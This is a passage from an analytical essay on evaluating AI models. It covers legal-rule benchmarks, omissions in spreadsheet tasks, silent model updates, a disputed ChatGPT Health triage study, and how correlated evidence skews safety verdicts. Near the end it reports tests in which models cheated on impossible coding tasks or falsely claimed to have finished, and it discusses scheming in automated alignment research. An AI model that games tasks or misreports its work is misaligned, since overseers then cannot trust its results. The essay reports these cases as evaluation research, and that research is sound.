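None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent models they tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose errors on family relationships mostly came from single steps. The closest evidence for newer models is Google DeepMind's test of simple prompts, where more reasoning removed nearly all of Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. That test had no separate questions about the parts, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from combining them better. But the result fits the other evidence, and the gap is probably small for current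 frontier models on short problems of this kind.

The same may not hold for work where nobody can quickly check the answer. A flood office finds out whether its deadline was right only when the water arrives, so there are few past cases to train on. The parts may also fit together in more complicated ways than a list of dates, as in legal rules with nested exceptions. An evaluator can still compare the model's answers to the parts with its answer to the whole, or use paired questions to see whether changing one part changes the conclusion.

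## Rules with exceptions and answers that must be complete

Many professional rules have the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". A model that applies such a rule has to judge A, B and C correctly and keep track of which cancels which. Another routine task is to list everything that meets a condition, such as every care home that must leave before the road floods. A model can judge each care home correctly and still leave one off the list.

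### One rule worked through all its cases

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions. One of these comes from an invented law on spacecraft crews:

- A: An applicant needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- B: People aged 60 or over are exempt from A.
- C: The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- D: Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt from A, whatever their age or mission.

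An applicant therefore passes if this is true:

A or (B and not C) or D

Anyone who meets A passes, so the exceptions matter only for people who don't. For an applicant without a licence, the results are:

| Age | Mission | Under 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | Suborbital | Fails | Passes |
| Under 60 | Orbital | Fails | Passes |
| 60 or over | Suborbital | Passes | Passes |
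| 60 or over | Orbital | Fails | Passes |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence in all three attempts. They seem to have treated the 1,000-hour exemption as available only to older pilots. Opus 4.6 also rejected a 60-year-old with a licence and 999 hours applying for an orbital mission. This applicant loses the age exemption but doesn't need it, because they meet A.

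A model can make mistakes like these and still score well. A, B, C and D can each be true or false, which gives 16 combinations. A model that grants the 1,000-hour exemption only to people over 60 gets 14 of them right. A model that ignores C gets 15 right, because C matters only for an older applicant on an orbital mission who meets neither A nor D. To test C, an evaluator needs paired questions about an older applicant who meets neither A nor D, one with a suborbital mission and one with an orbital mission.

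### Missed exemptions and false approvals

The full benchmark has 225 scenarios in four areas: two requirements for British citizenship, the spacecraft law, and an invented insurance policy for construction projects. The models received the complete rules and the facts they needed for each case. In March 2026 the strongest models answered every citizenship question correctly. The citizenship rules can be met in several ways, but they have no chain of exceptions like the spacecraft law's.

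On the 68 spacecraft scenarios, GPT-5.4 got everything right and Opus 4.6 got 61 right (89.7%). The team then ran each of the seven failed scenarios ten times, and Opus 4.6 was wrong all 70 times, so the errors were systematic. Each time, it rejected someone who qualified. The team wrote 20 of the 68 scenarios after seeing how models failed, so the error rate on ordinary applications would probably be lower.

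A prompt that warned about exception chains and told the model to consider each exemption independently reduced the missed exemptions from seven to four. But it also produced 20 false approvals, including approvals of people with 499 flight hours or an expired medical certificate. Accuracy fell to 44 of 68 (64.7%). An evaluator who retested only the seven failures would have concluded that the prompt helped. Simpson and colleagues tested only one such prompt, so a different one might work better.

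All three authors work for Aethis, which develops the rule engine they compare with the models, so they have a commercial interest in the result. A language model translates the law into formal rules, and the engine's logic solver applies them. The engine got all 225 scenarios right, but an answer counted as right if it agreed with the formal rules the engine was given. The result therefore shows that the solver applies rules consistently, but not that the rules capture what the law means.

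The team also used nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each case and the engine applied the rule. This combination got 900 of 949 cases right (94.8%), significantly more than Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 did alone.

Much of that advantage is hard to interpret. The team chose three of the tasks because their rules have several parts, and it saw the test cases while refining its system for them. It picked the other six at random. On those six, the engine's lead was statistically significant only over GPT-5.4, and the prompt format explains much of that lead. On one contract task, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses when the prompt included worked examples. Without the examples, its accuracy on the scored cases rose from 53.9% to 92.9%.

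The three chosen tasks are closer to the spacecraft problem. In eight of their 99 cases, the engine was right and Opus 4.7 was wrong, and the reverse never happened. This suggests that separating the facts from the rule can help when a rule has several parts, although a test on cases the team had not seen would be more convincing.

### When the model changes but its name does not

In April 2026 the team repeated its tests with the same prompts and model names. Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 scenarios about the spacecraft law right, up from 61, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4 had missed 2 of 58 insurance scenarios in March but got all 74 right in an expanded set.

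Chance could explain Sonnet's small drop but not Opus's improvement, because Opus had been wrong ten times out of ten on each of its failures. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models changed without notice. However, Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the name claude-opus-4-6 refers to one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The surrounding software, including safety filters and the logic that selects each word, can change, and Anthropic says this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

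A fault in the test software is another possibility, since one had already affected the team's results. An early version of the paper gave GPT-5.3 a score of 3 out of 11 on insurance exceptions, but the software had cut off some answers. The corrected score was 7 out of 11. The team also withdrew a score of 7 out of 11 for GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. They could find no program that reproduced the result, and a new run scored 11 out of 11.

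There is better evidence that models do change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The method repeatedly sends a model the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the method averages them over two periods and measures the difference. It then shuffles the samples between the periods many times to see how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

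The team checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 services at seven providers. The method is sensitive enough to pick up a single step of further training, so some of these changes may not have affected any answers. It also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities.

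Sometimes the provider announces the change but keeps the model's name. Abraham and Bucknall report in *Silent Updates* (2026) that the name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. They also found that none of the nine providers they examined discloses enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service is the one in the published safety tests. Anthropic came closest because it names the exact version it tested.

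A test result can therefore go out of date. A model that a flood office rejected in March may no longer make the error that ruled it out, and a model that the office approved and still uses may have started to misread forecasts. The office should date its results and regularly repeat the whole test, including the questions the model got right, since a new error could appear in any of them.

Even then, a perfect score on the old questions may not carry over to harder ones. Once the strongest models had mastered the insurance set, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder scenarios. GPT-5.4 got all of them right at low reasoning effort and 19 at its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning. Opus 4.7 got 18. GPT-5.4 at its default setting, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all approved the same claim, contrary to the reference answer. That answer may itself be wrong, because a non-lawyer wrote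 the reference answers for the insurance scenarios and no insurance specialist checked them.

### Stopping after the first correct answer

*From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models select every correct answer when there may be several. Its method, LogiHard, starts with an exam question with four possible answers, only one of them correct. It turns the answers into numbered statements and creates new options such as "only I", "I or II" and "not IV". If statement I is the correct one, all three options are true, and the model has to select them all.

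The best of twelve models, GLM-5, correctly answered 69.7% of hard questions in their ordinary form but 38.3% of the transformed ones. Thirty graduate volunteers correctly answered 79.5% of the transformed questions. Their score is only roughly comparable with the models' scores, because the volunteers all answered the same 30 questions while a program chose questions to suit each model's level. Across the models, accuracy was 31.2% when one option was correct and 12.4% when two or more were.

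Liu and colleagues found that 367 of the 408 failures they examined (89.9%) involved errors in turning judgements about the statements into a complete set of options. Errors in the underlying logic occurred in 86 (21.1%), and some failures had both. In 58.3% of responses to the transformed questions, the model stopped after one or two correct options, even though it had identified others in its reasoning.

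In one puzzle about driving restrictions, Opus 4.6 worked out that only statement I was true. It noted that the options "only I", "not III" and "not IV" were all correct, but selected just "only I", although the instructions were to select all the correct options. Its reasoning suggests that it looked for the single best answer, as most multiple-choice tests require. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to training on such tests, but they did not test this explanation.

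The 89.9% may be too high, because at least one question has a questionable reference answer. In it, a scholar argues that smoking and drinking may not shorten lives, because ethnic groups that avoid both die younger. Opus 4.6 judged that two statements challenge this argument. One says that these groups have a poor diet, and the other says that smoking and drinking cause deadly cancers. The reference answer counts only the first as a challenge, so the model was marked wrong for leaving out an option that says the cancer statement does not challenge the argument. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure to combine judgements, but the model's choice was consistent with its judgements of the two statements.

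### Six correct leases and three missing

Omissions also occur in ordinary office work. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) collects 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with a spreadsheet or data file. A grader checks each answer against an average of about 11 criteria, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them. For 39 of the requests, the criteria require the answer to include every qualifying item and no others.

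The best of 20 model configurations, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median was 19.3%. One missed criterion is enough to fail an attempt, so a failed answer may still be mostly correct. The professionals based the tasks on work where models had already failed them, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how models handle everyday requests.

One request was for tenancies with either a rent discount about to end or a break (a right to end the lease early) that could still be used. Nine tenancies qualified. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six with a discount about to end but left out the three that qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early. Those three breaks were on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them.

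Two standard measures describe this result:

precision = correct items listed / all items listed = 6/6 = 100%

recall = correct items listed / all items that qualify = 6/9 ≈ 67%

A manager who checks every tenancy on the list will find that all six entries are correct. This confirms the list's precision but cannot measure its recall, because the missing tenancies are not on the list.

Checking a few of the unlisted tenancies is only slightly better. Suppose the workbook has 100 tenancies, so that 94 are not on the list and three of those should be. A random check of ten unlisted tenancies has a 29% chance of including any of the three. Searching separately for tenancies that meet each condition would be more effective. A search for breaks would have found all three if the manager had also removed the filter.

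A reviewer can also ask the model for a yes or no on every tenancy, with a reason. A wrongly excluded tenancy then appears as a wrong "no" that the reviewer can check. The reviewer should also check that the number of answers matches the number of tenancies in the original file, in case the model skipped a hidden row.

An evaluator can use the same approach to find out why an item is missing, by asking the model about the missing tenancy alone. If the model answers that the tenancy qualifies, leaving it off the list was a combination error. If the model answers that it doesn't, the model misjudged the tenancy. The model may also never have opened the sheet with the breaks, which would be a search failure. Garre and colleagues did not ask these separate questions, so their example shows that the model left an item out but not why.

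A claim that a file does not contain something is just as hard to check. In another task, a product with a pending certification could go ahead only if a particular party was handling the certification. GPT-6 Astra recommended two products and said the workbook did not identify who was handling it. That information was on another sheet, and it showed that only one product was cleared. A manager could discover the mistake only by searching the workbook.

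## Emergency triage: a disputed finding

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than it requires. In February 2026, researchers reported in *Nature Medicine* that OpenAI's consumer product ChatGPT Health had under-triaged about half of the emergencies in their test. A later re-analysis found that such a figure can depend heavily on how the evaluator asks for the answer and on a case with a debatable reference answer.

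### What the test found

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and soon reported that about 40 million people a day were using it for health questions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that began two days after the launch and used 30 invented cases. Each case had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements, such as blood tests and vital signs, making 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions.

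The team ran every vignette under 16 conditions. These varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as poor insurance, and whether the message included an anchoring statement, such as a friend saying that it was nothing serious. For each of the 960 resulting prompts, the product had to choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: book an appointment for some time in the coming weeks
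- C: have a doctor examine you within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians set the reference answers with the help of clinical guidelines. They accepted a single level for half of the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other half. The results for the vignettes with a single correct level were:

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
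|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B (weeks) | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C (24–48 hours) | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D (emergency) | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

An average over all urgency levels would hide the failure on emergencies, much as the average for the chest X-ray program hid its weakness on untreated patients. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in only 9.0% of these 480 responses. Emergencies made up only 13% of the responses, so getting every one right would have raised its overall accuracy only from 66.2% to 73.1%.

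An average can also improve while performance on one kind of case gets worse. When these vignettes included measurements, overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, but under-triage of emergencies also rose, from 47% to 56%. Chance could explain the rise in under-triage. Still, someone who saw only the overall gain might have concluded that measurements make the product safer in an emergency.

The emergencies were an asthma attack in a 36-year-old and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in a 23-year-old. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The product under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. But it sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses about four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic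 reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

ChatGPT Health identified the danger in some of its explanations. In the asthma case that included measurements, the patient's blood contained slightly too much carbon dioxide, which ChatGPT Health called "an early sign you're not ventilating well". It then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

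This looks like a combination error, since the product recognised the warning sign and still gave the wrong advice. But the team did not ask about the sub-judgements separately. In the ketoacidosis case, the product correctly identified the condition as early or mild, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that it confused ketoacidosis with ordinary high blood sugar. If it judged that mild ketoacidosis can wait, that sub-judgement was wrong, and the product combined its sub-judgements correctly.

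### How much two conditions can show

In the peer review file published with the study, a reviewer told Ramaswamy that two conditions, asthma and ketoacidosis, were too few and that the team should acknowledge the need for more testing. The reviewer also argued that 960 runs are not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly affect the answers.

The product usually failed on asthma and seldom on ketoacidosis, so results within each condition were closely correlated. If that correlation was 0.7, the correction Kaur uses for related questions would make the 64 responses about as informative as 64 / (1 + 31 × 0.7) ≈ 3 independent ones.

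The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the evaluator includes. In their supplementary tables, Ramaswamy and colleagues give the results for each vignette, from which one can calculate several different rates:

| Emergencies included | Responses rated too low |
|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |
| The same, without the symptom-only asthma vignette | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
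| Ketoacidosis only | 5 of 32 (15.6%) |
| Asthma, ketoacidosis and the four textbook emergencies | 33 of 192 (17.2%) |

None of these figures is the product's failure rate on emergencies in general, because the team did not draw the conditions at random from the emergencies people ask about. The last row also combines results from two dates. The team tested the textbook emergencies on 27 January, more than two weeks after the others, and OpenAI may have changed the product in between.

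### The re-analysis

The original prompt resembled an exam. It required a letter and a confidence score, and told the product to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this format affects the results. They tested general-purpose models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region.

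Their first study used 17 new cases, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models averaged 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% when they received ordinary patient messages and could answer freely. The difference was much larger on the asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 0 and 25. Both Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

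The second study is a closer check, because it used the original 60 vignettes. Six models answered each of them twice, but only in the basic variant: a white man with no anchoring statement and no barrier to care. With the original prompt, they under-triaged 8 of 48 emergency responses (17%). All eight were about the asthma case without measurements. The numbers of responses that sent the patient to the emergency department were:

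| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, 16 variants | Six other models, basic variant |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |

This difference is not visible in overall accuracy. On the basic variants of all 60 vignettes, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% and the six models averaged 81.8%.

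The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the other models did not face the anchoring statements and other variations. ChatGPT Health failed on only one of the four emergency vignettes in the basic variant. The variations can greatly affect some models. In the first study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the symptom-only ketoacidosis vignette. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants without an anchoring statement, but in only one of the eight that included an anchoring statement. The 17% could therefore be too low for the full set of variants.

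### The same case answered by letter and in prose

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each original vignette as a patient's message without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two language models then acted as graders, converting the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all vignettes | Emergencies rated too low |
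|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The emergency rate tripled from the first row to the third, while overall accuracy changed by only three points. Forcing a letter also had opposite effects in the two studies, producing failures in the first and removing most of them in the second. An earlier version of the paper argued that format, not ability, causes triage failures and that natural conversation restores performance. The team has since withdrawn that general claim.

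The 50% figure makes the free-text answers that counted as under-triage look more alarming than they were. The graders put all of them at level C ("within 24–48 hours"), but the answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. The next level on the scale is "now", so the graders had no level that matched same-day care.

In 60% of all free-text answers, the advice depended on information the model did not have, such as a blood sugar reading. In a real conversation, the patient could supply it and the model could revise its advice. A test that forces the model to choose a letter or give a single free-text answer does not measure how well it would do that.

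The models wrote a new response for each format, so the experiment can't show that their advice stayed the same and only the scoring changed. Having to pick one letter may make a model more cautious.

Question format can also affect scores on medical tests that don't involve triage advice. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without an image. Without the images, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the answer options lowered this to 32.0%, but it did not lower the score when the images were included.

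### Which claims survive

The physician who checked the models' answers doubted that an asthma patient who can still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses must go to the emergency department at once. This was one physician's view, from an audit of only 24 responses, many chosen because they were hard to grade. But the doubt is reasonable for the version without measurements, which drops the carbon dioxide level and the other readings that pointed to failing lungs, yet keeps the emergency label.

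The asthma label looks even stricter when compared with the other reference answers. For 12 of the 30 cases, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, the three physicians accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health chose C in 73% of its responses to those cases, and all of those choices counted as correct. Its tendency to choose C was therefore an error in the asthma case but acceptable in most other serious cases.

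The evidence does not support the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, because that figure is based on two conditions and depends partly on a disputed label. The figure also can't be extended to AI models in general, since the six other models failed on only one of the four vignettes when given the same prompt.

The re-analysis did not test ChatGPT Health, so it cannot overturn the narrower finding about that product. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health told a patient with laboratory evidence of ketoacidosis to wait in 5 of 16 responses, and gave the same advice in 13 of 16 responses to an asthma case that included measurements. The product ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, with its own settings, so its failures may come from the model, the settings or the prompt. Distinguishing between these causes would require testing the product itself in several formats.

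The dispute over letters doesn't affect another finding from the original study. ChatGPT Health can display a banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version without measurements and in none of the 16 responses to the version that added normal test results. Normal blood tests don't make such a patient safer, so something went wrong regardless of which triage level was correct.

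OpenAI told Pulse Today, a news outlet for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. Ramaswamy had answered a similar objection during peer review. He defended the fixed format as a way to get reproducible results, but acknowledged that open answers might be more hedged and that the team had not tried other prompts. He also argued that the model would probably give worse advice to real users than it gave for the tidy vignettes, because real users leave things out. That is plausible, but real users can also answer follow-up questions, and the study did not test the effect of either missing details or follow-up questions.

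### Missed emergencies with high confidence

A reviewer also asked whether ChatGPT Health's stated confidence could have warned users about its mistakes. Its confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference was no longer detectable once the team compared responses to the same vignette.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) and reported high confidence in all 23 cases, so a hospital that sent only low-confidence answers to a doctor would have caught none of them. The chatbots were not necessarily more confident when they were wrong, because they reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings. At that rate, 23 ratings picked at random would all be high-confidence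 about 36% of the time.

The chatbots' explanations often had the same flaw as in the asthma case. They correctly described a patient as deteriorating badly, but recommended assessment within 24–48 hours because a more familiar sign of an emergency, such as active suicidal intent, was absent.

Unlike in the re-analysis, the answer format made little difference. The chatbots recognised 94.4% of these emergencies when they chose a letter and 96.2% when they gave a one-sentence recommendation. The result also held up reasonably well with different reference answers. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes independently, and pairs of them chose the same level only 63% of the time. When the team counted a vignette as an emergency only if at least three quarters of the clinicians had rated it as one, the chatbots missed 8.1% of emergencies.

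Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent rather than not urgent enough. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies, so evaluators need to report both kinds of error.

### Separate scores and harder cases

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues scored 21 models separately on each stage of diagnosis in 29 cases. They report that overall accuracy was 81% to 90%, but that the models often failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis, once they had all the information.

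Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A model failed a question unless it selected every correct option and no wrong ones. A model that independently judges each of ten options with 85% accuracy gets all ten right only about 20% of the time. The models also did worse at this stage on other measures, but by a much smaller margin. The team left optional reasoning settings off, so the models might have done better in normal use.

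Rao and colleagues propose a single score that is meant to reward balanced performance. It plots the accuracies a₁ to a₅ for the five stages as corners of a pentagon and measures the area, relative to that of a perfect model:

score = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with 90% accuracy at every stage scores 0.81, and one with 100% at four stages and 50% at the fifth scores 0.80, so the weak stage is again barely visible in the area. The five separate accuracies are more useful than the area.

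Models that perform similarly on clean cases can also differ on messier ones. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared seven models on clean case descriptions and found no significant difference in how well they judged which problem was most urgent. The team then made the patients' stories noisy, emotional or contradictory. For example, when a patient denied drinking but blood tests pointed to alcohol damage, a model had to rely on the tests. In contradictory cases, GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its initially correct assessments, compared with 6% for DeepSeek's model.

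A compressed version of a Qwen model changed its answers as rarely as DeepSeek's model did, but its stability was not reassuring because it found very little of the relevant information in noisy stories. All four larger models judged urgency consistently, changing only about 5% of their correct answers under stress. This suggests that noisy stories impair some medical judgements more than others.

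Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 vignettes, three times each. The models answered freely in Chinese, and 89% of their responses matched the reference triage level. Four models recognised all 25 emergencies every time, but with so few cases, their failure rate on similar ones could still be as high as 11%. Kimi 3.0 missed one emergency at least once, and Claude Opus 4.8 missed three.

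One of these was a possible early case of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection of the genital area. The patient had diabetes, swelling, numbness and a mild fever. Claude attributed the numbness partly to diabetic nerve damage and recommended an ordinary appointment "today or tomorrow". Two urologists agreed that waiting was dangerous and explained why the lack of severe pain or high fever was not reassuring.

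Correct triage did not guarantee safe advice either. Two models told a patient with a trapped, swollen foreskin to go to the emergency department but also gave detailed instructions for treating it at home. The urologists judged the instructions unsafe because repeated attempts could delay treatment. A test that scored only the triage level would have given both responses full marks.

### What a reference answer needs

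A triage level is harder to verify than the flood deadline of 11:00, which anyone can recalculate, and even mathematics benchmarks contain wrong reference answers. An evaluator can count a disagreement as the model's error only if the reference answer follows from what the model was told. Experts should therefore label exactly the text that the model receives. If the evaluator removes the measurements from a vignette, experts who have not seen the fuller version need to label the shortened one.

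They should also work independently and settle the reference answers before they see any responses, as Cai and colleagues' urologists did. If competent experts still disagree, the evaluator can accept more than one answer, which can change the score. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 gave the preferred triage level in 77.3% of responses and an acceptable one in 88.7%. The evaluator has to fix the list of acceptable answers in advance, because a list written afterwards could be used to excuse whatever the model did.

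The answer options need to include the advice a good clinician might give. Adding "see a doctor today" to the triage scale would have avoided much of the argument over the free-text answers. For conditional advice, the evaluator can write the patient's replies beforehand and score the recommendation the model reaches after asking its questions.

Finally, someone has to check separately what the model recommended and whether that recommendation was acceptable. In the re-analysis, the physician re-examined 15 contested responses and always agreed with at least one of the two graders about what the model had literally advised. But the triage level the physician considered right fell within the original study's accepted range in only 6 of the 15. For the other nine, the evaluator would have needed more clinicians, not better grading, to settle whether the model was wrong.

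## Combining uncertain evidence: how correct findings give a wrong verdict

Anyone who has the three facts about the flood can check the deadline by subtraction. Many high-stakes decisions rest instead on findings that only make a conclusion more or less likely, such as ten experiments that each suggest an AI system is safe, or the opinions of five reviewers. Probability theory can combine such findings, but someone must first judge how much they depend on one another. A mistake in that judgement can make the verdict badly wrong even when every finding is correct.

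### The argument about automated safety research

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published an argument that this could happen on a large scale. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine a plan to let AI agents do alignment research, which is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Each generation of agents would help to show that the next one is safe. The paper assumes that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they don't covertly pursue goals of their own, and argues that the plan could fail anyway:

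1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. It has to show a low risk and also be calibrated, so that systems with an estimated risk of 1% turn out to be scheming about one time in a hundred.
2. This involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a test reveals about behaviour outside the test, because nobody can safely let a powerful system loose to see whether it does harm. Another is combining pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are linked.
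3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people or agents carried it out.
4. Such errors are harder to find in the agents' work. Training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, produce more research than people can check, and may use arguments that people can't follow. And because they share weights and training data, their mistakes are more likely to coincide.
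5. In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes. In this one, a mistake could come to light only after a dangerous system is in use.
6. The agents therefore have to do these tasks reliably the first time. Human feedback alone can't teach them to, since approval doesn't show that an answer is correct. Developers would have to train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, or split the hard judgements into parts that people can check.

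The paper cites developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already make such errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they predict that reviewers will miss them in future research.

The paper separates errors in single pieces of research from errors in combining them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py". The model would then know that it is being tested, so the test's result would be wrong. An aggregation failure is a combination error in which the sub-judgements are probabilities. It can happen even when every result is right and comes with an honest statement of its uncertainty.

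Ten papers might all conclude that a system is safe, for example, but rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail. Papers can also be linked by the agents' training, by biases that the human reviewers share, or by a common method. Some links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique. Others may appear only when systems change. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once.

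### Ten favourable results

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A team considers a system equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then runs ten experiments on it. Each has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it is not. All ten results are favourable.

If the experiments are independent, each favourable result doubles the odds that the system is safe:

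odds = (0.8 / 0.4)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

P(unsafe) = 1 / 1,025 ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten experiments assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. There is a 20% chance that this is false, and in that case each result has an 80% chance of being favourable whether or not the system is safe. A safe system still produces ten favourable results with a probability of 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.1074. For an unsafe system, the probability is now:

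0.8 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0215 = 0.0216

P(unsafe) = 0.0216 / (0.0216 + 0.1074) ≈ 17%

The risk is about 170 times higher than the team would estimate by treating the results as independent. More experiments of the same kind would hardly reduce it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is false.

| Favourable results | Risk if independent | Risk with the shared assumption |
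|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

The same amount of doubt does much less harm when the experiments don't share it. If each experiment relied on a different assumption, with its own 20% chance of being false, ten favourable results would leave a risk of only 0.6%. But if ten papers relied on the same assumption and each correctly stated a 20% doubt, a reader who treated the doubts as separate would calculate a risk of 0.6% instead of 17%.

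The team could lower the risk to about 5% by basing five of the ten experiments on a different assumption from the other five. It could lower the risk to about 2% by checking the single shared assumption, if the check cut the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2%. But the 20% is a guess, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. With a guess of 50%, the same ten results would leave a risk of 33%.

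### When consistent reviewers disagree with themselves

The ten results mislead because they share an assumption. Opinions can also combine badly even when the people who hold them are independent and consistent. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) describes the standard example, the discursive dilemma or doctrinal paradox. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it.

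| | Valid contract | Broke it | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's own answers are consistent. Most judges accept that there was a contract and most accept that the defendant broke it, yet most find the defendant not liable.

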